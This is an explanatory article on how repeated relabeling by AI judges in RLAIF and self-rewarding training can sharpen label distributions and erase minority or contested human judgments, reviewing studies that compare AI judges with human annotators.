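# How repeated AI labeling erodes minority and ambiguous judgments

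## Judges, labels and relabeling rounds

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting text and much of its behavior from training on comparisons. In each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and labels the better one. Developers collect thousands of these labels and train the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, researchers and companies have also used language models as annotators, which cost much less. A language model that labels data this way is called an *AI judge*.

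The model trained this way can then judge the next batch. This makes little difference when people agree about which response is better. When they disagree, the judge reduces a divided opinion to a single label, and a new model learns from that label and goes on to label similar questions. After enough rounds, the less common answer may disappear from the data and from the models trained on it, even though many people still favor it.

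### One item through the loop

A user might write that a scan has found advanced pancreatic cancer and ask how long people usually live. A blunt response gives the median survival in months. A cautious one explains that outcomes vary, gives no number and suggests asking the oncologist.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two responses and 60 prefer the blunt one. The item's *label distribution*, the share of annotators who choose each label, is then 60/40, and its *modal answer*, the label with the largest share, is "blunt". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines such a share as the probability that a random annotator from a target population prefers one response to the other. A hundred oncology nurses might split 30/70 on the same pair, so anyone who compares a judge with people has to say which people. That group's label distribution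 is the *human reference distribution*.

An AI judge now takes over. It receives the prompt, the two responses and an instruction about what counts as better, and it assigns a probability to each verdict, say 70% to "blunt". The developers can record only the more probable verdict, draw a verdict at random according to the probabilities, or keep the probabilities. The choice matters a good deal over many rounds. In this example, they keep the probabilities.

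Next comes training. In the standard pipeline the developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each response a single score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one response beats the other. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(blunt preferred to cautious) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_blunt − r_cautious))

The annotators' 60/40 split corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the judge's 70/30 split to about 0.85, roughly twice as much. The next stage trains the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model.

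The resulting model is a new *generation*, and one pass from labeling to finished model is a *relabeling round*. In the second round, the new model is the judge. The 100 annotators take no part, so their split survives only to the extent that the first judge's labels preserved it. *Sharpening* is any step that raises the share of the most common answer and lowers the shares of the others, as the first judge did when it moved the top share from 60 to 70. The direction of a judge's error has to be measured, since a judge can also err toward an even split.

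Some items are dropped before training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an experiment on a very small model, had a judge label 382 pairs of responses twice and kept only the 307 pairs with consistent verdicts, 240 for training and 67 for testing. The other 75, about a fifth, were discarded. Such a filter removes unreliable verdicts, as intended, but it probably also removes close calls, where opinions are likely to be divided.

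### Label entropy

To follow an item over several rounds one needs a number for how divided its labels are. *Label entropy* supplies one. If the possible labels have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A unanimous item has an entropy of zero. With two labels, the maximum is 1 bit, at a 50/50 split. A 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits (0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971), and a 95/5 split has 0.29 bits.

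Entropy alone makes the early part of a loss look small, because its curve is flat near the middle and steep at the ends. When the judge in the example moved the item from 60/40 to 70/30, entropy fell only from 0.97 to 0.88 bits, or 9%, while the cautious answer lost a quarter of its share. A move of the same ten points from 85/15 to 95/5 lowers entropy by 0.32 bits.

Entropy has other limitations. A 60/40 item and a 40/60 item have the same entropy, so the figure doesn't change when a judge reverses that majority. Averaging over a dataset hides more. Mean entropy is 0.5 bits when half the items are unanimous and half are tied, but also when every item splits 89/11. Finding out what happened to a minority answer therefore requires each item's label shares as well as the entropy.

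### Why annotators disagree

The 60/40 split on the cancer question could have several causes. One is annotator error. Some annotators may have skimmed the cautious response, missed its last sentence and marked the wrong response. They might well answer differently if asked again.

Annotators may also disagree because the prompt does not say whether the writer is the patient, a relative or a nursing student. Those who picture a student will want the number, while those who picture a frightened patient may not. This is an *ambiguous item*, meaning that its wording or missing context allows more than one reasonable label. Adding a line of context would lead many of the annotators to agree.

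But people can agree on every fact of the case, including who is asking and why, and still disagree about the label. Some put a patient's right to a straight answer first, while others worry more about how a bare figure affects someone who reads it alone at night. This is a *contested item*, one that people disagree about because their values or priorities differ, and neither a second look nor more context will resolve the disagreement.

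The label distribution alone does not distinguish these cases. A 60/40 split can come from sixty annotators who firmly choose one label and forty who firmly choose the other, or, on average, from a hundred annotators who all waver and each mark "blunt" six times in ten. Asking everyone a second time separates the two, because firm annotators always repeat their first answer, while waverers whose answers are independent repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The forty firm votes are a *minority judgment*, a label that some annotators give consistently but that is not the most common answer. Repetition does not expose ambiguity, though, because an annotator who pictures a student today will probably picture one next week. Detecting ambiguity requires supplying the missing context and collecting labels again.

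Standard training methods make none of these distinctions. Halpern and colleagues describe them as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one common truth. That assumption is sensible for questions with a right answer. On contested items, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting a single reward means settling a conflict between values by a hidden rule, not just estimating an answer. Someone therefore has to decide whether a particular disagreement is noise before calling its disappearance an improvement.

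A minority answer on one item also differs from the viewpoint of a minority group. If 100 annotators split 60/40 on each of ten items, the forty could be a fresh mix each time, so that a typical annotator is in the majority on about six items and in the minority on four. Or the same forty people, who might share a religion, a profession or an experience of illness, could be in the minority on all ten. The two datasets have identical label distributions and entropies for every item, but training on the modal answer discards some of everyone's answers in the first case and all of one group's answers in the second. The two cases can be told apart only if the dataset records who gave which label. If a community makes up 5% of the annotators and answers unanimously against everyone else, its view appears as a 95/5 split, which looks just like a few slips of attention.

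### From constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

RLHF already contained a small amount of AI labeling. People compare a limited number of responses, and a reward model trained on these comparisons then scores everything the language model produces during training. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that this saves human labor, because a preference model can keep choosing between responses automatically after people do an initial round of labeling. The next step was to replace the initial human labels with AI labels too.

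Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, took that step for one part of its data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. Humans guided the training through short written principles, the "constitution". In the first phase, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful responses, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second phase, that model produced two responses to each prompt. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, the two responses as options A and B, and one principle, drawn at random for each comparison from a set of 16. The researchers scaled the probabilities it gave "A" and "B" to add up to one and used them as the label.

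The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The researchers mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so about 57% of the reward model's training labels came from AI. Crowdworkers who later compared the assistants found the one trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained on human feedback.

Under one of the 16 principles, the feedback model picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. That is enough to decide how to answer a request for help with breaking into a neighbor's wifi. But the principle supports either response to the cancer question, so the verdict depends on how the feedback model happens to interpret it. Bai and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. The feedback model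 would still have to interpret a broader constitution case by case.

The method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance on all three. AI feedback improved a model over its supervised starting point even when the labels came from the same saved copy of the model that training started from. In another variant, an off-the-shelf language model gave rewards directly during training, without a reward model in between, and this did better than ordinary RLAIF.

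The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response with the probability that an AI judge does. The result then depends on how closely the judge's probability matches the human one and on how the judge's bias affects later training. The two probabilities may also measure different things. A judge's 60% may reflect its uncertainty about which response is better, whereas the annotators' 60% is the share of people who preferred that response.

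Constitutional AI ran the process once, but *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) repeated it, with each generation labeling data for the next. The team, from Meta and New York University, first fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model had written the gradings, and the researchers kept those whose ranking matched a human one. The fine-tuned model, M1, was the first judge.

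M1 then generated four candidate responses to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal. This produced 3,964 pairs, which they used to train M2. They repeated the process with M2 to produce 6,942 pairs for training M3, with no new human judgments in either round.

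The method worked by the usual measure, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which counts how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo. The rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. GPT-4 was the evaluator, so one AI judge was assessing the work of another. Pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest also trains the model on the judge's clearest preferences. If M1 reliably scored the blunt medical answer slightly above the cautious one, M2 would be trained to prefer the blunt answer, with no information about how narrow the margin had been.

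Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call this the first widely noted case of a genuinely recursive training loop. Later work added more stages. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers had the model grade its own gradings, and it extends self-rewarding to the individual steps of a mathematical solution. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a "gold-standard" judge to label preference data, trains smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to match it, and then uses those judges to train a further model. Both stages aim for agreement with the gold-standard judge. This makes the experiment well controlled, but if the first judge has already lost a minority judgment, a later model that agrees with it perfectly has lost that judgment too.

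### What developers disclose

AI feedback has since changed form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces a shift from pairwise preferences toward rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge uses to score a response. Rubrics extend reward-based training to tasks that have no checkable answer. The judge may then produce a score during training instead of a stored label, but the problem is the same for items people disagree about, because which response gets the higher reward still depends on somebody's criteria and a model's interpretation of them.

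The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current system of this kind. The developers at DeepSeek use rules and test cases for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, they have dropped the conventional reward model, which required extensive human annotation. They instead write rubric-guided training data and use a generative reward model (GRM), a language model that scores the responses. The model being trained serves as its own judge ("the actor network natively functions as the GRM"), and reinforcement learning improves its responses and its grading together.

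This is well-documented self-judging, but it differs from the sequence M1, M2, M3 because the judge changes with the model at every update, so there are no separate rounds to count. The report says that the developers adapted the training pipeline of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, but not that DeepSeek-V3.2 labeled data for its successor. Later, the developers train more than ten specialist models and distill them into one by training the final model to match the specialists' full output probabilities on text the final model generates. Any preferences the specialists acquired from grading themselves can reach the released model this way.

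*DeepSeek-V4* says little about the human contribution. It says the method needs only a "minimal set of diverse human annotations", but not how many, who the annotators were or how they were diverse. It does not print the rubrics, and its account of the reward model does not explain what happens when annotators disagree. It calls the scoring "highly robust" but reports no measurement of how the scores compare with the spread of human opinion.

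Other disclosures are less detailed or second-hand. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses explicit criteria for success, tool use and evaluation, both to make its training data and to optimize the model. The survey's summary does not identify the judge that applies them. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, went through substantial post-training to align its behavior with the values in Claude's constitution. The description of the training method does not identify who or what compared the responses.

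Anthropic's *teaching claude why* reports that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training used standard chat-based RLHF data. The "human" in RLHF is part of a method's name, so it is weak evidence about who did the labeling. In the 2022 system, human and AI labels went into the same reward model, and everything after the labeling ran exactly as in RLHF.

Public evidence shows that the loop works as a research procedure and that at least one major developer now has a model grade itself in training, but not how common either practice is. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can observe frontier laboratories' work only through what the laboratories publish, and that this hides the most about the most advanced systems. None of the developers' statements described here gives the share of labels or rewards that came from a model, or the number of rounds between the current judge and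 the last human annotators.

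## How well AI judges reproduce the spread of human opinion

Developers publish little about how their judges' labels compare with the spread of human opinion, but academic researchers have compared the two on public data. They give people and models the same items and measure how far apart the answers are. They do this before any relabeling, so the results describe the labels that a first round would start from.

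An AI judge can match human annotators in three ways. On the cancer question, where 60 of 100 annotators preferred the blunt response, a judge matches the *modal answer* if it favors the blunt response, even if it does so every time. It matches the *amount of disagreement* if its labels split as unevenly as the annotators' do, so a judge that splits 40/60 matches perfectly while favoring the response fewer annotators preferred. It matches *who holds which view* if it can predict how particular groups would label the pair, such as the oncology nurses' 30/70 split rather than the overall 60/40.

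### Getting a distribution from a judge

Researchers can measure the spread of human opinion by counting the labels that different people give an item. A single model is one annotator, so they have to estimate its distribution another way. They can read the probability it assigns to each answer, ask it the same question many times and count the verdicts, or ask it to state a percentage for each answer. They can also ask several models and count each as one vote. These methods can give quite different results for the same item.

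In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other multiple-choice questions. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, came much closer to the human distributions when they stated percentages than when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. The main results therefore use stated percentages for tuned models and answer probabilities for base models, which have only learned to predict text.

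*SimBench* measures how well a model can predict the spread of human opinion when asked to. An AI judge normally gives only a verdict, so its labels probably reflect less of that spread than the *SimBench* results suggest.

### The modal answer

When people largely agree, models usually give the same judgment. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments of them, about 32 each, from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and readers decide whether they behaved badly. The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. When at least 90% of people agreed on a dilemma, the models' shares were close to the human ones.

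Models also did well at applying written definitions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and turned each study into a yes/no question, such as whether a text is about taxes. The three researchers and thirteen models answered the questions using the same codebook. On texts where two of the researchers agreed, the models matched the third about 89% of the time in the seven studies with more reliable human coding, and 81% in the other seven. On texts where the two disagreed, the figures fell to 66% and 65%.

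Those percentages include agreement by chance, which is high when nearly every text gets the same label. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By this measure, every model except the oldest agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the more reliable studies, alpha was 0.61 among the coders and between 0.47 and 0.64 for these models with the coders. In the less reliable studies, it was 0.28 among the coders and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models.

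*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for legal interpretation. Three law-trained annotators and ten models read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether its reasoning follows a law's text or its purpose. The possible answers were two opposing views and "Unknown/Hard to Say". Models agreed with annotators most on the five questions where annotators agreed most with each other. On those questions, annotators agreed with each other 76% to 81% of the time, and models agreed with them 75% to 79% of the time. Annotators were most divided on the question about formal versus substantive equality, where they agreed with each other 50.8% of the time and models agreed with them 48.2% of the time.

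Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, reached a less favorable result. They tested 42 judges on questions and answers in Indian languages. Their central comparison uses five of those judges and the 1,182 answers that had scores from three separate human raters. These answers cover health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Judges and raters scored each answer on three rubrics: task quality, which concerns requirements that a rater can verify, and linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, which the researchers class as subjective. For each rubric, they calculated the average correlation between two judges, between a judge and a rater, and between two raters.

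| Rubric | Judge and judge | Judge and human | Human and human | Judge–human as a share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other almost exactly as much as the raters agreed with each other, but they agreed with the raters much less. The judges therefore matched the raters' overall level of disagreement but not their scores. A developer who saw only the agreement among judges could not detect this mismatch.

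Comparing a judge with several people is easy to get wrong. A common approach is to correlate the judge with the average of the raters and compare the result with the correlation between two individual raters. But an average is an easier target than a person, because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If k raters have equal variance and an average correlation r_HH with one another, and the judge has an average correlation r_JH with each of them, then its correlation with their mean is

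r_JH × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) r_HH))

With three raters, this raises the judges' correlation for task quality from 0.418 to 0.519. The judges then appear to beat the human figure of 0.474, although their scores haven't changed. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same increase in their data.

The *reference-matched* comparison removes this advantage. The researchers hold out one rater, average the other two raters' scores, and compare both the judge and the held-out rater with that average. Each result is an angle whose cosine is the correlation, so 0° is perfect agreement and 90° is none. On task quality, the judges averaged 60.7° and a held-out rater 56.4°, so the judges still did worse by 4.3°. The gap was more than twice as large on the subjective rubrics, at 11.0° on linguistic acceptability (75.4° against 64.4°) and 9.3° on hallucinations (73.1° against 63.8°).

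These correlations summarize all 1,182 answers and don't show how often a judge missed the most common answer on any particular one. The study's second dataset, which is closer to preference training, contains 2,430 pairs of health answers from which judges and people chose the better one. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.445 between judges but only 0.128 between judges and people. Because the dataset pools its human annotators, nobody can calculate how well they agreed with each other or how much of the gap comes from noisy human labels.

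Several differences could explain why Nakamura and colleagues found near-parity with people and Mukherjee and colleagues did not. The political science coders were three doctoral students at one university, working from a codebook that defined the category. The Indian raters judged matters such as whether the language was acceptable, in languages for which models probably have less training data. Language alone can't explain the difference, since the same judges came much closer to the same raters on task quality, although that was the only verifiable rubric. The results also varied by language, with judge–judge agreement exceeding judge–human agreement by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

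### The amount of disagreement

Hu and colleagues score a model on the whole distribution, not just its top answer. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. With two options, it is simply the difference in one option's share, so a judge at 70/30 is 0.1 away from annotators at 60/40. The score compares this distance with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

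score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / average distance of a uniform guess)

The average covers all the questions in a dataset. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that only matches the uniform guess scores zero. Suppose the average distance is 0.25. On the cancer question, a judge at 70/30 scores 60, a judge at 45/55 scores 40, and one that always answers "blunt" scores −60. The 45/55 judge favors the minority response but still scores far higher than the judge that always gives the modal answer. The score is therefore useful for measuring spread, but a poor guide to whether a model found the modal answer.

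The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning a uniform guess was closer to the human answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better. More reasoning before the answer brought no meaningful gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped to 39.46 with a reasoning budget. Models did best on ordinary survey questions, but even the strongest often scored below a uniform guess on conspiracy beliefs and on rating jokes, which is quite close to what a judge does.

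Results also differ between settled and divided questions, which the average doesn't show. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning improved the score by as much as 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. With two options, that is a split of roughly 76/24. On more evenly divided questions, the tuned models were generally worse than the base models, for reasons discussed in the next section. The 60/40 cancer question, with an entropy of 0.97, would be well within that range.

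Models show the same weakness in their actual verdicts when sampled repeatedly. In the study by Russo and colleagues, the best single models differed from people by 0.25 in the share of "acceptable" verdicts across all the moral dilemmas. Where people were almost evenly split, the GPT models differed by about 0.34, which is equivalent to a model splitting 84/16 when people split 50/50. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". They also drew on a narrower range of values in their explanations. Ten moral values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, made up 81.6% of the models' value mentions, while the ten most common human values made up 35.2% of people's.

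Some of this gap may arise because people judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings. To keep the models from recognizing the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post in abstract terms. A retelling that leaves out an awkward detail could make a close case look easier than it was.

Models may still disagree more on the texts that divide human coders. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement across their 13 models with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is zero when all models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies with more reliable human coding, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the three coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. For 13 models, 0.25 is roughly an 11–2 split.

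The study shows that people and models find many of the same texts difficult. It doesn't show that 11–2 is the right amount of disagreement, because three coders can only split 3–0 or 2–1, which is little evidence of how many people in a larger group would dissent. Much of the disagreement also came from ambiguous items. When the researchers rewrote one underspecified codebook, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed with the coders more. The study offers little evidence on whether models would also divide on contested items.

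In the legal study, the models could express doubt by choosing "Unknown/Hard to Say". All ten chose it more often when the annotators split 2–1 than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models hesitate on the same questions as people. But the pattern may be somewhat weaker than it looks, because with three possible answers, a three-way split always includes one annotator who chose "Hard to Say". Some of the increase may be agreement with that person.

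Expressing doubt is also different from recording a disagreement. If one annotator finds that an opinion follows the text and another finds that it follows the purpose, the label "Hard to Say" records neither reading. For seven of the ten models, the most common mismatch was that an annotator chose a side and the model's label was "Hard to Say."

A judge can use a wider range of scores without agreeing more closely with people. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on human labels of the health answers. Before training, the models' scores varied across answers only 0.32 times as much as human scores did. After training, the ratio was 1.08 and the models used the full scale, but mostly for distinctions that the human raters hadn't made. The average angle between the models' scores and the human scores stayed between 87° and 88°, where 90° would mean no relationship.

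### Who holds which view

Groups of people rate model responses differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. People within each group also disagreed about toxicity, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group examined. A judge that assigned one opinion to all women or all conservatives would therefore miss the disagreement within those groups. The study did not compare any AI judge's ratings with these groups' ratings.

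Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, estimated how likely a model was to agree with human annotators from different demographic groups. They used four datasets in which people had labeled comments or emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. All four datasets included the annotators' gender and education, and three also included race. Three models labeled the same texts with three different prompts, producing 75,223 labels.

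The estimates all lay between 0.46 and 0.55, and no group consistently scored higher. Models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators on one of the toxicity datasets. The entropy of the human labels predicted agreement far better than any demographic attribute did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data.

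That result is good evidence against large, consistent favoritism by gender, race or education. But average agreement can hide a loss that affects only a few items. Suppose two groups give the same labels to 95 of 100 comments and opposite labels to the other five. A judge that gives the first group's label every time agrees with that group on 100% of comments and with the second on 95%, yet it reproduces none of the judgments that set the second group apart. Detecting this would require a separate analysis of the items on which the groups disagree.

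For one part of their benchmark, Hu and colleagues chose survey questions on which demographic groups differed strongly and asked five leading models to predict the answers of a named group instead of the general population. Scores fell for every model. The average drop was 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they are and 4.97 for political groups, but only 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. These results are close to a worst case because of how the questions were chosen. Even so, the small drop for gender fits the findings of Brown and colleagues, whose analysis would not have revealed the larger effects because it did not cover religion or politics.

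Giving a model a demographic profile doesn't reliably bring its judgments closer to the spread of human opinion. Russo and colleagues tried prompts that assigned the model an age and a gender drawn from the forum's users. The resulting distributions were slightly further from the human ones than those the best GPT models produced without a profile.

Some views are already missing from the responses an AI judge is given to compare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, studied the responses that models write rather than the verdicts they give. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose the best of four responses to each, three of which the researchers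 had prepared to reflect different values. The analysis placed people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize security, to self-expression. Within every country, people's choices spread widely over both scales.

Twenty-one models then wrote their own responses to the same prompts. In English, their average positions were almost all secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of people's preference scores. A GPT-4o judge estimated each response's position, and it was 80% to 91% accurate on responses whose values the researchers already knew. Sets of four responses sampled from one model included at least one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that reflected survival values 30% of the time. A judge can't record a person's preference for a kind of answer that isn't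 among the candidates, even if it matches human opinion perfectly on the candidates it receives.

The studies that compare models with people cover different parts of the question:

| Study | Modal answer | Amount of disagreement | Who holds which view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The score does not isolate it | Best score 40.80 out of 100; tuning hurts on evenly divided questions | Worse for named groups, especially by religiousness |
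| Russo and colleagues | Close match when people agree | Too little near even splits | Profiles by age and gender do not help |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 58–66% of human agreement on subjective rubrics, 88% on the verifiable one | Judges differ from each other about as much as people do on subjective rubrics | No data |
| Nakamura and colleagues | About as close to a coder as coders are to each other | Models split more where coders split | No data |
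| Zheng and colleagues | Models and annotators find many of the same questions hard | More "Hard to Say" where annotators split | No data |
| Brown and colleagues | Less agreement where annotators divide | No data on spread within a model | Small, inconsistent differences by gender, race and education |
| Zhang and colleagues | No data on verdicts | Responses vary less than people's preferences | Traditional and survival values largely missing from responses |

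### Disagreement across models and spread within one judge

Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement between different models, but a relabeling round may use only one. Suppose 13 judges label the cancer question, and nine always answer "blunt" while four always answer "cautious". Together they split 69/31, fairly close to the annotators' 60/40. But a developer who relabels with just one of the nine gets a dataset with no "cautious" labels for that question.

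Thirteen copies of a single judge that answers "blunt" with a probability of 9/13 would have the same average split. In that case, any one of them could pass the division on, provided that the developer records its probabilities or samples from them. The two panels differ in where their disagreement comes from. If judge j answers "blunt" with probability p_j, and p̄ is the average over all judges, then

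p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of p_j

The left side is the disagreement in the pooled labels, equal to half the Gini impurity. On the right side, the average is the spread within individual judges, and the variance is how much the judges differ from one another. The total is 0.213 in both panels, but it is all variance between judges in the panel of unanimous judges and all spread within judges in the panel of copies. A loop with one judge can pass on only that judge's spread.

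Experiments suggest that individual models contain some information about the spread of human opinion. Nakamura and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt changed most models' answers more often on texts that human coders disagreed about. Running a single model repeatedly could also reveal ambiguity, though not equally well in every case. Labels collected by asking a judge once, with one fixed prompt, would show neither effect.

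Using several judges helps a little. When Russo and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all their models, the average difference from people was 0.22, compared with 0.25 for the best single models. Where people were almost evenly split, the difference was about 0.30, compared with 0.34. The gain is respectable given that the pool included several weaker models, but most of the difference from people remained.

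Combining AI judges can't add a view that none of them holds. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of one to five judges and compared each average with the same two-rater reference, where a lower figure is better. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat a held-out human rater, at 55.5° against 56.4°. All five judges together still did worse than the rater on linguistic acceptability, at 67.6° against 64.4°, and on hallucinations, at 65.5° against 63.8°. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number of such judges would only reach 66.5° on acceptability and 64.6° on hallucinations. That extrapolation rests on five judges, and the remaining gap on hallucinations is under one degree. But the comparison also favors the panel, because averaging cancels the judges' individual noise while the human score comes from a single rater.

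Choosing judges from different companies may not make them independent. In the same study, the three most similar pairs of judges on the health answers each combined models from different developers. The 21 models Zhang and colleagues tested included open and commercial systems, yet their English responses clustered at the same end of both value scales.

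## Why tuned models concentrate on one verdict

Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were worse than their base models at predicting evenly divided opinion. Possible causes include the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, and the list of labels it may choose from. To separate these causes, researchers change one, keep the rest as fixed as they can, and compare the answers.

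### Alignment tuning

*Alignment tuning* is the training that comes after next-word prediction. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses, and continues with preference training such as RLHF or DPO. In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how alignment tuning changes a judge's scores. They had the base and tuned versions of four small open models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) score the same translations and grammar corrections from 0 to 9. For each item, they drew ten scores and averaged them.

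The base models used much of the scale, but the tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even though the human scores were distributed quite differently across language pairs. Sato and colleagues measured this clustering with *kurtosis*, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when most scores share one value and a few lie far from it. If a judge gave 98 of 100 translations an 8 and the other two a 2, its scores would have a kurtosis of 45. On English–German translations, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5, tuning raised the kurtosis of Gemma's scores from 0.3 to 128, Mistral's from 0.4 to 53 and Llama's from 2.5 to 21.

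English–German was the extreme case. Kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons on grammar but in only 15 of 28 on translation. Those 15 included all seven language pairs for Gemma and only one for Qwen. The tuned models were also better judges overall, with scores that correlated more closely with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons. Sato and colleagues suggest that the base models followed instructions poorly and scored partly at random, so some of the spread lost in tuning probably carried no information.

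Kurtosis also describes how scores vary across items, but identifying a contested item requires knowing how scores vary for that item. A judge that scores nearly every item around 8 might give the same score on each draw or different ones, and averaging ten draws hides the difference.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a measure that applies to a single prompt. Their *branching factor* is

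B = e^(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the model's whole response (in natural-log units) and N is the response's length in tokens, the words or word pieces a model writes one at a time. B is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks from exam questions to story writing, tuning cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a response the fall was sometimes tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Tuning mattered far more than model size, model generation or the complexity of the prompt.

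For a verdict that takes one token, a 60/40 split has a branching factor of 1.96 and a 95/5 split has 1.22. But the measured fall in branching factor reflects less variety in wording as well as in content. If tuning makes a model open every response with "Sure", its branching factor falls, but its labels aren't affected. The result is therefore strong evidence that tuning concentrates probability, but weaker evidence about how much it reduces a judge's uncertainty over a verdict.

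Some developers release a copy of the model after each training stage, which lets researchers compare the effects of the stages. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. In a separate set of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either of two preference methods then lowered it to about 2.17. A variant of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest responses lowered it less in that second stage.

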